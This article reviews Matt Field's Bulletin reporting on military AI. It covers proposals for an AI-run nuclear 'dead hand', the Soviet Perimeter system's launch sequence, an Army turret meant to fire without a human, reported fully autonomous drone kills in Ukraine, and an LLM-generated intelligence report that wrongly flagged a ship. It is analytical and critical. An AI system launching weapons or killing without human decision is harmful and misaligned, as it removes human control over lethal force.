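# Matt Field's reporting on AI risk and military AI for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

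## Matt Field's career and his role at the Bulletin

Matt Field is a journalist and an associate editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the nonprofit magazine that publishes the Doomsday Clock, a yearly symbol of how close humanity is to global catastrophe. Since 2019 he has written for the magazine about artificial intelligence (AI) as a danger in war and public life. His subjects have included AI in the control of nuclear weapons, faked video, online disinformation, drones, and the risk of chatbots helping someone make a biological weapon. By 2026 he was also editing other people's articles on AI and biology. His training is in journalism, so the quality of his articles depends a good deal on his choice of sources and how he used what they told him.

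Before joining the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Matt Field was a news producer for Japanese public television and covered the White House, Congress and presidential campaigns, according to his staff page, *Matt Field*. He has also worked as a print reporter in the Midwest and on the East Coast, and has a master's in journalism from Northwestern University. The page has no dates, so the order of the television and print jobs is unclear. The Bulletin's *Annual Report 2018* lists him among five new staff members that year, when the magazine was hiring editors to expand its coverage, but does not give the month he joined.

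Field's staff page lists him as an "associate editor", but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) twice called him its "biosecurity editor" in its newsletter of January 1, 2026. The titles are probably compatible, since "associate editor" appears to be a rank and "biosecurity editor" the subject that goes with it. A colleague, Jessica McKenzie, has been described in both ways. Ahmed (2021), in *McKenzie joins the Bulletin as associate editor*, reported that McKenzie had taken a post with that title to oversee climate coverage, and by December 2025 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) was calling McKenzie its climate editor.

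Sara Goudarzi, the Bulletin's disruptive technologies editor, is responsible for AI as a general subject. In the January 2026 newsletter, Goudarzi looked back on a year of AI and the power of technology companies, while Field picked the best biosecurity articles, many of them about Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s changes to US public health. Field had also interviewed the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm about whether the United States was ready for another pandemic. In its newsletter of January 1, 2024, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) also had Goudarzi review disruptive technologies and Field review biosecurity, and Field's selection included coverage of AI as a possible aid to bioterrorists. In recent years, then, Field has dealt with AI mainly in connection with biology.

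An undated list of articles on the website of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists includes three by Field, all under Disruptive Technologies. One is also labeled Biosecurity and another Opinion, so the pieces he wrote himself include argument as well as news reporting.

### The magazine and its subjects

Manhattan Project scientists started the Bulletin in Chicago in 1945 as a mimeographed newsletter, after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In an interview held by the Nuclear Museum, a former director of the Bulletin traces the idea for it to the period before the first test of the bomb in New Mexico, when project scientists signed a report on how dangerous the weapon would be. They did not claim to be policymakers, but they thought that citizens who knew the bomb's effects better than anyone had a responsibility to tell the world. Eugene Rabinowitch, who was closely involved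 in the report, became the Bulletin's founding editor.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists covers AI as well as nuclear weapons because its founders expected the bomb to be the first of "many dangerous presents from the Pandora's Box of modern science", a phrase it still quotes in its *About us*. Rachel Bronson, then its president and chief executive, gave a fuller explanation in the annual report for 2018. She wrote that AI promised enormous benefits but could also cause unemployment on a global scale and "remove agency from the battlefield". Jaan Tallinn, a member of the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, feared that it could "erase humans from the narrative". Bronson compared managing such technologies to the task the Manhattan Project scientists faced after 1945.

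The comparison is persuasive as an account of the magazine's motives. It is weaker as an argument about AI, because the founders were writing about a weapon that had already destroyed two cities, while Bronson's list was mostly forecasts.

The Bulletin has three main areas: nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, meaning new technologies that could do very large harm. Biosecurity is the effort to prevent and contain dangerous disease outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. The Bulletin's *2025 Annual Report* puts it under disruptive technologies with AI, but the website gives it a separate tab. An article on an AI-enabled bioweapon (one that AI has made easier to design or produce) could go under either heading.

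AI was a small part of the Bulletin's focus when Field began writing about it. John Mecklin, editor-in-chief from before Field's arrival until 2026, told the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) in 2020 that about 40 percent of the focus was nuclear and 40 percent was climate. That left roughly a fifth for everything else, including AI and biology. Mecklin saw disruptive technologies as a "threat multiplier" for the nuclear and climate threats. The figures appear in the introduction to a later CJR interview, *Q&A* (2023).

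PBS called the Bulletin "a science-oriented advocacy group" in *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight* (2026). The Bulletin describes itself as an independent nonprofit media outlet and says it has more than 500,000 website readers a month and publishes a magazine every two months. Both descriptions have some merit, because the organization publishes journalism but also promises to "move people to action" and admits to a prejudice against extinction. Its choice of subjects, including Field's, therefore probably leans toward danger, but the accuracy of any particular article has to be checked against its sources.

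### The Doomsday Clock

The artist Martyl Langsdorf designed the Doomsday Clock, which dates from 1947 and uses midnight to represent apocalypse. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board, not its editors, decides each year how close the hands are to midnight, in consultation with the Board of Sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates. Daniel Holz, who chairs the Science and Security Board, is an astrophysicist at the University of Chicago and the founding director of its Existential Risk Laboratory. Other members include Jill Hruby, who ran the US National Nuclear Security Administration until January 2025, the atmospheric scientist Inez Fung and the biodefense specialist Asha George. Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's president and chief executive, sits on the board ex officio.

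The editor-in-chief has put the board's conclusions into words. The *2020 Doomsday Clock statement* (Mecklin, 2020) lists Mecklin as its writer, and he was the named editor again in 2026. Field does not appear to have written about the Clock under his own name, and there is no basis for treating the board's views as his.

On January 27, 2026, the board moved the Clock from 89 seconds to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. It had stood at two minutes in January 2019, shortly after Field joined. The settings are collective judgments, and a four-second change does not measure anything, so the board's reasoning is more useful. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board mainly criticized governments. It said that Russia, China, the United States and other major countries had become more aggressive and nationalistic, and that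 cooperation against every large danger had suffered. The board described AI as one of those dangers and as something that made others worse.

The board's first concern was military use. All three of those powers were bringing AI into their defense sectors. In its longer discussion, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), the board treated logistics and planning as relatively benign uses and command and control as a possible problem, especially where nuclear weapons are involved. It cited the head of US Strategic Command, who had said that a human would always make the final decision on nuclear use but that AI might conceivably become part of the systems that inform it. The board replied that a human in the loop is not enough if that person relies too heavily on a system whose workings nobody can inspect. This worry is reasonable, but the board's evidence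 for it was a commander's remark about what was conceivable, and it gave no example of such a system in service.

The board had stronger evidence for its concerns about information. It cited deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. The board wrote that Russia and China had used them in disinformation campaigns, and that President Donald Trump had shared AI-generated videos promoting the "medbed", a health care conspiracy theory. Its larger fear was that a public unable to agree on facts would be unable to deal with nuclear war, pandemics or climate change.

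The board wrote at more length about biology. In the biosecurity section of the full text of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), it reported that new AI tools could design proteins, including harmful ones, and that genome language models (systems trained on genetic sequences much as chatbots are trained on text) could design new, working viruses. It concluded that the risk had grown over the past year because these tools had few safeguards against misuse and surprise favors an attacker. It did not cite any attempted attack as evidence.

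The board also objected to the Trump administration's decision to revoke an earlier executive order on AI safety, and noted that the European Union was under pressure from Washington and industry lobbyists to delay or weaken parts of its AI Act. It asked the United States, Russia and China to negotiate guidelines for military AI, particularly in nuclear command and control, and asked governments to cooperate against AI-assisted biological threats. Its section on AI is about people and states using the technology badly or trusting it too much, which Field has also reported on. The section does not discuss a superintelligent machine escaping human control, the scenario that dominates much public argument about AI.

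### Warnings of extinction and a change of editor

In the spring of 2023, leading figures in AI, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed a 22-word statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi wrote the Bulletin's article about it. She cited the computational linguist Emily Bender, who had accused the industry of shouting about a monster to distract people from what it was already doing, such as taking data and polluting the supply of information.

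Mike Laws of CJR, who thought Goudarzi sounded skeptical, then emailed Mecklin to ask what the newsroom thought of the warning. Mecklin declined to give a newsroom position. He answered that the article was short and had simply reported the statement and the disagreement around it. He himself thought such warnings would be useful if they pushed governments to take the downsides seriously and start building "management regimes" for AI.

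Laws asked how it could be odd for the makers of AI to sound the alarm about their own work when the Bulletin's founders had done the same. Mecklin replied that he saw no conflict, since staff and contributors had always held a variety of views. He gave the example of a *Newsweek* article, co-written by the Bulletin's chief executive, whose headline called AI the nuclear bomb of the 21st century. He added that scientists and policy experts differed significantly over whether and when machine superintelligence would arrive, and that members of the Science and Security Board had discussed those differences.

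Field does not appear in the interview, but it is still relevant to his work. If staff and contributors hold conflicting views, nobody can infer Field's opinion of extinction risk from his job at the Bulletin.

Mecklin's time as editor-in-chief ended in 2026. On August 5, Mecklin (2026), in *Apply to be a 2026 Bulletin Editorial Fellow*, was still inviting applications for fellowships in biosecurity and "disruptive technology/AI". That same month, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What's new at the Bulletin* page welcomed his successor, Sharon Weinberger. Weinberger has spent much of her career on military science and technology. Talking Biz News, in *Weinberger joins WSJ as national security editor*, lists earlier posts at Yahoo News, *Foreign Policy* and *The Intercept*. Nearly everything Field has published at the Bulletin appeared under Mecklin, and it is too early to know whether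 a new editor will change what Field covers.

### Bylines and page data

Metadata on the Bulletin's website can mislead anyone collecting Field's work. On September 4, 2026, the magazine published Steph Guerra's *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026), an opinion article on AI-designed viruses. Guerra's name appears under the headline, but the page's metadata for search engines and social networks has Matt Field's name in the general author field and in the "Written by" label that can accompany a shared link. Other entries in the same metadata correctly list Guerra as author and Field as editor.

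The same error appears on other articles. The data for Mecklin's call for fellows lists its editor, Sarah Starkey, in the "Written by" slot. In October 2026, the slot for *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) also listed the article's editor, François Diaz-Maurin. Most likely the site's software fills the slot with the name of whoever prepared the page. A search tool or citation manager that relies on it could credit Field with Guerra's opinions, and the mistake would be hard to notice because Field does write about AI and biology.

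Articles under Field's byline are his own work, though the views of the people he quotes are theirs. When he edited an article under someone else's byline, it is evidence that he worked on the subject, but the argument is the writer's, and editors regularly publish arguments they would not make themselves.

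## AI in nuclear command: Field's articles of 2019

Matt Field wrote two articles in 2019 about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, links and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and order or withhold a nuclear strike. In *Strangelove redux*, published on August 30, Field (2019) reported that two US deterrence specialists had proposed an AI system able to order nuclear retaliation. On December 20 he covered *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, a working paper by Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) on the wider risks of automation. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and then a Bulletin columnist, was the main critic in the August article and a co-author of the December paper. Because both articles draw on his expertise, the second is not independent support for the first.

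### The case for an American dead hand

A dead hand is a system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack kills the country's leaders. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued for one in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, published on the national security website War on the Rocks. Adam Lowther had held nuclear policy posts in the federal government. Curtis McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel, had spent 17 years in the nuclear forces and their supporting organizations.

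They argued that new weapons were reducing the time the United States would have to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have needed hours to reach the country. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might leave six minutes between launch and impact. Other new cruise missiles fly low and on winding routes, so radar may not detect them, and an enemy could use them first against the command system. In the time remaining, the United States would have to detect the attack, the president would have to choose a response, and the order would have to reach the forces. If Russia or China came to believe that the United States could not do all this in time, deterrence would be weaker before anyone fired.

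Lowther and McGiffin suggested that the president decide in advance, rather than during a crisis, which response should follow each kind of attack. An AI system would detect an attack, select the matching response and send the order.

They also offered three alternatives. The United States could strengthen its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, for example by moving land-based missiles from silos to roads and railways. It could invest in intelligence about enemy preparations and adopt a policy of attacking first. Or it could place nuclear missiles near its adversaries' borders and coasts, giving them the same short warning and a reason to negotiate. The two men thought that waiting to retaliate meant accepting many American deaths, that preemption was contrary to American values, and that arms control would fail if one power such as China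 refused to take part.

The problem they described is serious, but the six-minute figure is less certain than it looks because, by their own account, adversaries were still developing hypersonic cruise missiles. They thought AI might ease the time pressure "to a small degree", but conceded that six minutes would remain a fundamental problem for a president.

### Whether Field's summary was fair

Field wrote in his headline that US experts "propose having AI control nuclear weapons", and in the text he described their solution as giving AI control over the launch button. This is stronger than what Lowther and McGiffin wrote. They said that the United States "may need" such a system, warned that AI was "no panacea", and added that their primary concern was not which option the country chose. Field listed the alternatives and quoted the phrase "predetermined response decisions", but he left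 out the warnings and did not explain that a president would have approved the responses beforehand. His tone was also mocking, with a reference to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Still, Field's main reading, that Lowther and McGiffin "clearly appear to favor" the AI option, is fair. Their article is built around that option, they state in their title that America needs a dead hand, and the system they described would direct nuclear forces without waiting for a new human decision. Motherboard framed the proposal the same way and called it a terrible idea. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, also opposed the proposal but described it more carefully, as an argument that the United States should consider such a system.

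Lowther and McGiffin later removed much of the doubt with a second article on the subject, "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever", which War on the Rocks published on March 28, 2024. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, cite both articles as arguments that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter a nuclear attack.

### Petrov, the pilots and the missing data

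Field based his historical objection on the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty on September 26, 1983, when a satellite warning system reported five incoming US missiles. Petrov correctly judged the signal to be an error and reported a false alarm. Field thought it at least uncertain whether an AI system would have made the same decision.

Petrov's own account makes the episode look like a closer call than Field's short version does. Horowitz and colleagues recount that the system gave the warning its highest level of confidence, with a siren and a red screen flashing "launch". Petrov later said he had a funny feeling in his gut and put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. The incident is good evidence that an automated warning can be badly wrong and that a person may catch the mistake, but one case cannot show how often a person would.

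The next objection was automation bias, people's tendency to trust what an automated system tells them, even against their own judgment or other evidence. Field described a study in which pilots told researchers they would not believe an automated engine-fire warning without corroborating evidence. In a simulator they believed it anyway, and afterward they reported corroborating evidence that had not existed. Field did not name the study or give the number of pilots, so his readers could not judge how strong the result was.

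Horowitz and colleagues cite related evidence from flight-simulation research that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Participants who worked with a very good but imperfect automated aid tended to make more mistakes than those without it. Some missed problems because the aid had not pointed them out, and some followed the aid even when their training indicated danger.

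In 2003, at the start of the Iraq War, US Army crews operating the Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say over firing both times, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Horowitz told Field that automation might mean "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment", a danger the Patriot shootdowns illustrate, or that there would be no Petrov at all.

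Horowitz's other technical objection was the lack of data. Developers usually train AI systems on large sets of examples, but no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so an early warning system would have to learn about attacks from simulations. Lowther and McGiffin had partly conceded this, writing that a computer can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly but that nuclear conflict offers no such practice. The objection applies less to detecting launches, because states regularly test missiles and sensors record those launches. But nobody has a record of how a country behaves just before a nuclear attack, and Horowitz and colleagues note that a state preparing to strike first might look much like one preparing to defend itself.

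Tangermann's *Air Force-Affiliated Researchers Want to Let AI Launch Nukes*, Futurism's article on the proposal, credited the data argument to Field, although it was mainly Horowitz's. The mistake is understandable, because Field introduced the point in his own words before quoting Horowitz, but it presented an expert's judgment as a journalist's.

### Whether a secure second strike makes speed unnecessary

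Horowitz doubted that the United States would build such a system. He told Field that if the country's forces can survive an attack and strike back, it can tolerate some loss of warning time "because you always have the ability to retaliate". On this view, the president does not have to decide within six minutes, or even within 30.

Field cited Lowther and McGiffin's reply, from their article, that a second strike means somebody has already made a first strike. They also warned in the article that a first strike could kill national leaders and damage both the arsenal and the means of commanding it.

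That is true, but it supports their proposal less than it seems to. An AI system that launched US missiles within seconds would not stop enemy missiles already in the air. It could save some US weapons from destruction on the ground, and it might discourage an attack by making retaliation look more certain. Both benefits are small if submarines at sea can already retaliate and everyone knows it. The proposal is stronger on who would give the order. If an attack killed the president and cut the communication links, surviving submarines might wait for an order that never came. But that risk is at least as much a reason for tougher communications and clear succession as for an automated launch.

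### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union had also feared losing its leaders, and built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which Field described as semiautomated. If the system detected signs of a nuclear explosion and found that the military hierarchy no longer existed, three officers in a bunker were to launch small rockets that would fly across the country and trigger the remaining missiles.

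Horowitz and colleagues give more of the sequence, drawing partly on interviews with former Soviet officers:

1. Leaders would switch the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, seismic shocks and pressure would look for a nuclear detonation on Soviet territory.
3. If they found one, the system would check for communications with the General Staff.
4. If no order to halt came within a set time, somewhere between about 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority would pass to duty officers in the bunker.
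5. The officers would launch communication rockets, which would transmit launch codes to missile silos below.

Accounts differ on whether the Soviet Union ever put a dead hand into service. Some former officials said that it studied or developed one but never used it, though they may have meant a fully automatic version. Others confirmed that Perimeter was active but were vague about how automated it was. Lowther and McGiffin date its deployment to the late 1980s and cite a former commander of Russia's missile forces who said it still worked and had been improved. Field wrote only that some reports suggested it was still in place.

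Field also wrote that the system was intended to enhance deterrence, which is questionable because Moscow did not tell Washington about it. A threat cannot deter an adversary who does not know about it, as Dr. Strangelove points out in a film scene that Field's article retells. According to the former officers' accounts in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, the purpose was to calm the Soviet Union's own leaders. If retaliation was certain even after their deaths, they had less reason to launch hastily on an ambiguous warning.

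This makes Perimeter a poor precedent for the American proposal. Perimeter was supposed to wait for a nuclear explosion, and people still had to fire the rockets. Lowther and McGiffin wanted a system that would act on "its own assessment of the inbound threat". A false alarm like the one in 1983 would not have set off Perimeter, because no bomb had exploded, but it might have set off their system. Field ended his article on this difference, remarking sarcastically that the US system would be better because it wouldn't necessarily wait for a detonation.

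### The December article and the working paper

Less than four months later, *As the US, China, and Russia build new nuclear weapons systems* (Field, 2019) took up the broader question of how much automation would go into the arsenals that several countries were rebuilding. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Field that the working paper's three authors wanted to understand both the stabilizing and the destabilizing effects. This starting point was more balanced than the August article's because Field was no longer reporting on one alarming proposal.

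Horowitz and colleagues expected governments to automate more when they feared losing their ability to launch a second strike. A country that thought an enemy could destroy its weapons or cut off its leaders might accept a great deal of risk of accidents, while one confident that it could retaliate would see little reason to. By this reasoning, Russia or China was more likely than the United States to build something like a dead hand, and a US effort to gain a military advantage could push them toward it.

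The same fear affects how a country sets its warning systems. A country that fears missing an attack will want sensitive alarms, which produce more false alarms. The three authors cite research finding that Chinese officials worried more about a missed attack than a false alarm, while US officials had the opposite priority.

Automated advice can also reinforce what leaders already believe. The KGB developed a computer program, VRYAN, to compare US and Soviet strength so that Soviet leaders would know when a preemptive strike was necessary. Intelligence officers tended to send in information that matched the leadership's suspicions. The program's results then confirmed those suspicions, without any need for a malfunction, and added to the fear surrounding Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983.

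The authors discussed weapons as well as warning systems. If a state sent a nuclear-armed drone on patrol, it would rely on radio links and onboard software to control it, with no crew to intervene if either failed. An American stealth drone without nuclear weapons had come down in Iran in 2011. Non-nuclear weapons could also create nuclear danger. Autonomous forces might fight so quickly that a losing government felt forced to escalate before it understood what was happening, or an automated cyberattack might stray into an enemy's nuclear command network.

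But the authors also thought that automation could make communications more reliable, reduce accidents and give leaders more time by sorting information quickly. They considered the potential risks large but did not decide whether the net effect would be good or bad, which was reasonable given how little evidence existed. Several of the mechanisms they described had occurred in some form, but the nuclear consequences were mostly inferred.

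### What still holds in 2026

There is still no sign that any country has handed a nuclear launch decision to AI. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that AI must not replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons, though the agreement is nonbinding. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US lieutenant general, wrote that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures, but thought AI was almost certain to enter related systems, such as intelligence and surveillance.

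The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) appears to contradict him. It summarizes a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists, who took it as given that AI was already part of some NC3 components. Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as AI. The Arms Control Association's *'Skynet' Revisited* notes that many US command systems already included automation. The specialists worried much less about AI for maintenance or weapons research than about AI that advises a president.

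Automation bias is the 2019 objection that has held up best, and it may become more serious as AI improves, since people trust a system more when it is usually right. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a recent example reported by CNN, in which an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to produce an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept it by force. The title overstates the evidence, because stopping the ship might not have led to war. But the incident was a false alarm between nuclear powers, and it happened with people in charge throughout.

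Slovic and Lin made a related argument in the Bulletin on October 2, 2026, that AI could contribute to a nuclear war even if it never launched a weapon, recommended a strike or gave false information. They relied on research into psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims. In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner. Support for the strike was 31.6 percent when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent when it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both options together, only 5.1 percent chose the deadlier strike, but total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40 percent.

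Slovic and Lin concluded that more accurate AI would not by itself lead to wiser decisions. The survey gives that conclusion some support, since all respondents had explicit casualty figures. However, it did not test AI, and members of the public answering a questionnaire are only roughly comparable to a president with military advisers. The clearest lesson for AI is that the options a system presents could change what the decision-maker chooses.

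Current AI models can reason about situations that were not in their training examples, so the objection that a system must have seen many nuclear attacks before it can be useful is no longer convincing. Missing data is still a problem for testing, because nobody can check such a system against a real nuclear crisis, and good performance in peacetime may give false confidence. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) still identified the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key challenge.

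Horowitz's point about a secure second strike depends more on how technology develops. Both Shanahan and the specialists convened by the Federation of American Scientists warned that AI could help an attacker find hidden weapons, including submarines and mobile missiles. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues thought this fear was overstated. Underwater sensors have short ranges, drones run out of power, data travels poorly through seawater, and an attacker would have to find every submarine at nearly the same time. Better software does not remove those physical limits. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani also doubted that a president would unquestioningly believe an AI system that reported the locations of China's weapons with complete certainty. Horowitz's point therefore still holds for the United States, but a government that merely believes its weapons are exposed could put them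 on higher alert or automate their use.

In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues thought cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to lead in adopting machine learning, especially for nuclear operations. That now looks doubtful, since the Pentagon has adopted an "AI-First" strategy, although US Strategic Command still promises human control. Horowitz and colleagues also doubted that a country could use automation to make a nuclear threat believable, because an adversary cannot see what the software will do. In a newer survey experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries that came to its aid. Respondents found the nuclear threat more credible when it was automated, and were more willing to back down. The result gives an aggressor a reason to try automated threats, although a real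 government would still have to convince its adversary that the automation existed.

Lowther and McGiffin's concern about time also remains relevant, but speed is a doubtful remedy. One panelist at the Federation of American Scientists meeting argued that delay can calm a crisis because it leaves room for diplomacy. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Daryl Kimball (2026) of the Arms Control Association warned that faster warfare could leave commanders choosing from lists of algorithm-generated options. Like the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, he thought a human in the loop was not enough, a view the Patriot shootdowns support, and he added that governments have not agreed on what the phrase requires. Singer, in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, is more optimistic about the machines and does not expect AI to start a nuclear war anytime soon. His position is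 compatible with most of these warnings, which are about what people may do with AI.

On July 16, 2026, more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed a declaration in Rome on AI and nuclear weapons. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), in *AI for peace*, reported that the gathering urged world leaders to halt the AI and nuclear arms races. Kimball proposed more specific measures: a commitment by the nuclear powers to keep human control over any use of the weapons, automatic barriers against AI actions that could lead to escalation, independent audits, and a move away from plans for prompt retaliation. These would require talks among Washington, Moscow and Beijing. In September, Kimball wrote that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with Moscow or Beijing on nuclear weapons since the last US-Russian treaty limiting long-range weapons expired in February.

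## Deepfakes, disinformation and drones: reporting from 2019 to the Ukraine war

Between his two articles on nuclear command, Matt Field wrote about an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each. In *Top US Army official*, published on October 22, Field (2019) reported that the US Army's acquisitions chief, Bruce Jette, wanted a tank turret that could find and kill targets by itself. Jette planned to add safety controls once the system worked. The article is short and relies heavily on other outlets, but it raised the question of whether human approval is a fixed part of a weapon or something its owner can switch off. The war in Ukraine has made that question more pressing.

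### The self-firing turret

Jette, a former tank operator with a doctorate from MIT, was speaking at a conference of the US Army's professional association. He described a turret connected to an AI system that could tell a Volkswagen from an infantry fighting vehicle and then "shoot it". Once a soldier switched it on, the system would search for targets, classify them, choose one and fire. "Did you hear me anywhere in there say 'man in the loop?'" Jette asked.

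His reason was mainly about engineering. He said developers who built each function separately and then tried to join them would face "1,000 interface problems". He preferred to build the whole sequence first and then add an interface for any safety concerns. At another of the association's events that May, he had said it was easier to put "breakpoints" into a complete system than to make piecemeal functions work together. At a breakpoint, the machine would presumably stop and wait for a person.

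Field's most useful contribution was finding the May remarks in a little-noticed YouTube video, because they showed that Jette's October comments were not a slip. Much of the rest came from other outlets. *Defense News* had already covered the October speech, and two of the three experts in the article, Paul Scharre and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, had given their comments to *Quartz* in February. Field got an email from the third, Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and other technologies. He asked the Army for comment but got no reply. He did not quote any engineer on whether Jette's method was sound.

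Field also left out most of Jette's military argument. Jette told defense reporters in January 2019 that limits on AI in weapons could slow the Army's reactions, according to *Army Looking at AI-Controlled Weapons to Counter Enemy Fire* (2019). "Time is a weapon," he said. Lowther and McGiffin made a similar argument for an automated nuclear response, but it is stronger for a tank, because the slower crew may be hit before it can fire.

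### How well Field's criticism holds

Field's headline, "Build AI weapons first, then design safety", is close to what Jette said. But Jette was describing the order of development, and in the remarks Field quoted, he did not say the Army would send the turret into battle before adding the controls.

Russell made the best argument against the plan when he told *Quartz* that requirements for human control "will be dropped as soon as it's politically convenient". Jette's method would make them easier to drop. If a turret can already do everything without a person, the person's approval is an extra step that a commander under pressure can ask to remove.

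Conn could have made her argument stronger. She wrote that Jette had pointed out that meaningful human control was unlikely to be feasible, and Field repeated this without objection. But in the remarks Field quoted, Jette said almost the opposite, that breakpoints were easy to add. Conn could instead have used Jette's boast that the machine was much faster than he was, because an army that makes a person approve every shot gives up some of the speed it built the system to get.

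Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, compared the Army program to a car's blind-spot warning. Field replied that this did not seem to capture what Jette later described. Field was right that the two descriptions differed, but Scharre had spoken before both of Jette's speeches and may have had a more modest version of the program in mind.

Field's account of the policy was too reassuring. He wrote that the Defense Department "mandates human control in autonomous weapons systems", but the policy, Directive 3000.09, sets a looser standard. Its core requirement, dating from 2012, is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Federalist Society's *Advancements in Drone Warfare Create New Challenges in Fielding Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, someone who launches an autonomous drone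 with preset limits on where and when it can operate may satisfy the rule even if nobody intervenes during the mission. The Bulletin also ran an article, "US killer robot policy: Full speed ahead", whose summary warned that the policy let the Pentagon buy and use technology that could kill by machine decision.

Jette's turret was therefore not clearly forbidden, though readers of Field's article could easily have thought it was. The directive also calls for rigorous testing before the military fields such a weapon, and for troops who understand how it works. These requirements were more relevant to a plan that left safety until last.

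There is no public sign that the Army has fielded a turret like the one Jette described. The US military has instead used AI mostly to help people find and strike targets faster. SecurityWeek cited a case study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used AI to target artillery as efficiently as the best unit in recent American history, with 2,000 fewer service members. Helen Toner, whose research center published the study, said people still made the crucial decisions. That is some evidence against Russell's prediction so far, but it doesn't show how much thought each decision gets when far fewer people do the work. Automation bias could make their approval a formality.

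### What drones do by themselves in Ukraine

Other writers have done much of the Bulletin's work on drones. Sara Goudarzi, Scharre and four others wrote the six articles filed under "drone" on its website. The evidence from Ukraine is still a good check on Field's 2019 article, because the war has given both armies strong reasons to remove the human step.

Jamming is one of those reasons. A drone that depends on a radio link to its pilot is useless if the enemy cuts the link, so Ukrainian companies have moved some of the pilot's work on board. The newsletter writer craigssmith reports in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that these companies' drones can hold a course under jamming, match what the camera sees to a target a person has selected, and fly the last part of the attack without continuous control. This takes only cheap single-board computers, sometimes with an added Nvidia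 module, and fairly small neural networks. Ukraine's defense ministry also has more than two million hours of drone footage, with millions of labeled military objects, for training systems to recognize Russian equipment.

In these attacks a person still chooses what to hit. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight as still critical in decisions to engage. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, someone who had spoken with several branches of the Ukrainian military explained that developers could put a target-recognition chip and an autonomous-flight chip in the same drone, which could then find a target and decide to strike it.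 The military did not allow this, the person said, because it did not yet trust the technology.

On June 10, 2026, a report surfaced that Ukrainian forces had once used drones that killed without a human deciding to attack. Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI, described the report that August in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Around mid-2024, near the contested town of Chasiv Yar, 10 drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI, and killed Russian soldiers. The drones' makers or users called this "Terminator mode".

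The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and engage targets without a person. Developers have a commercial interest in making their products sound advanced. The Ukrainian company Saker made a similar claim in 2023, when it said it had fielded a fully autonomous weapon, the Saker Scout, as Scharre (2024) noted in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*.

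The Chasiv Yar report is still plausible. According to GZERO Media, a military rule and soldiers' distrust of the technology keep Ukrainian drones from choosing targets, and an army can relax a rule for one test. The report is also compatible with the CSIS finding, because one test with 10 drones would not change how the rest of the army fights.

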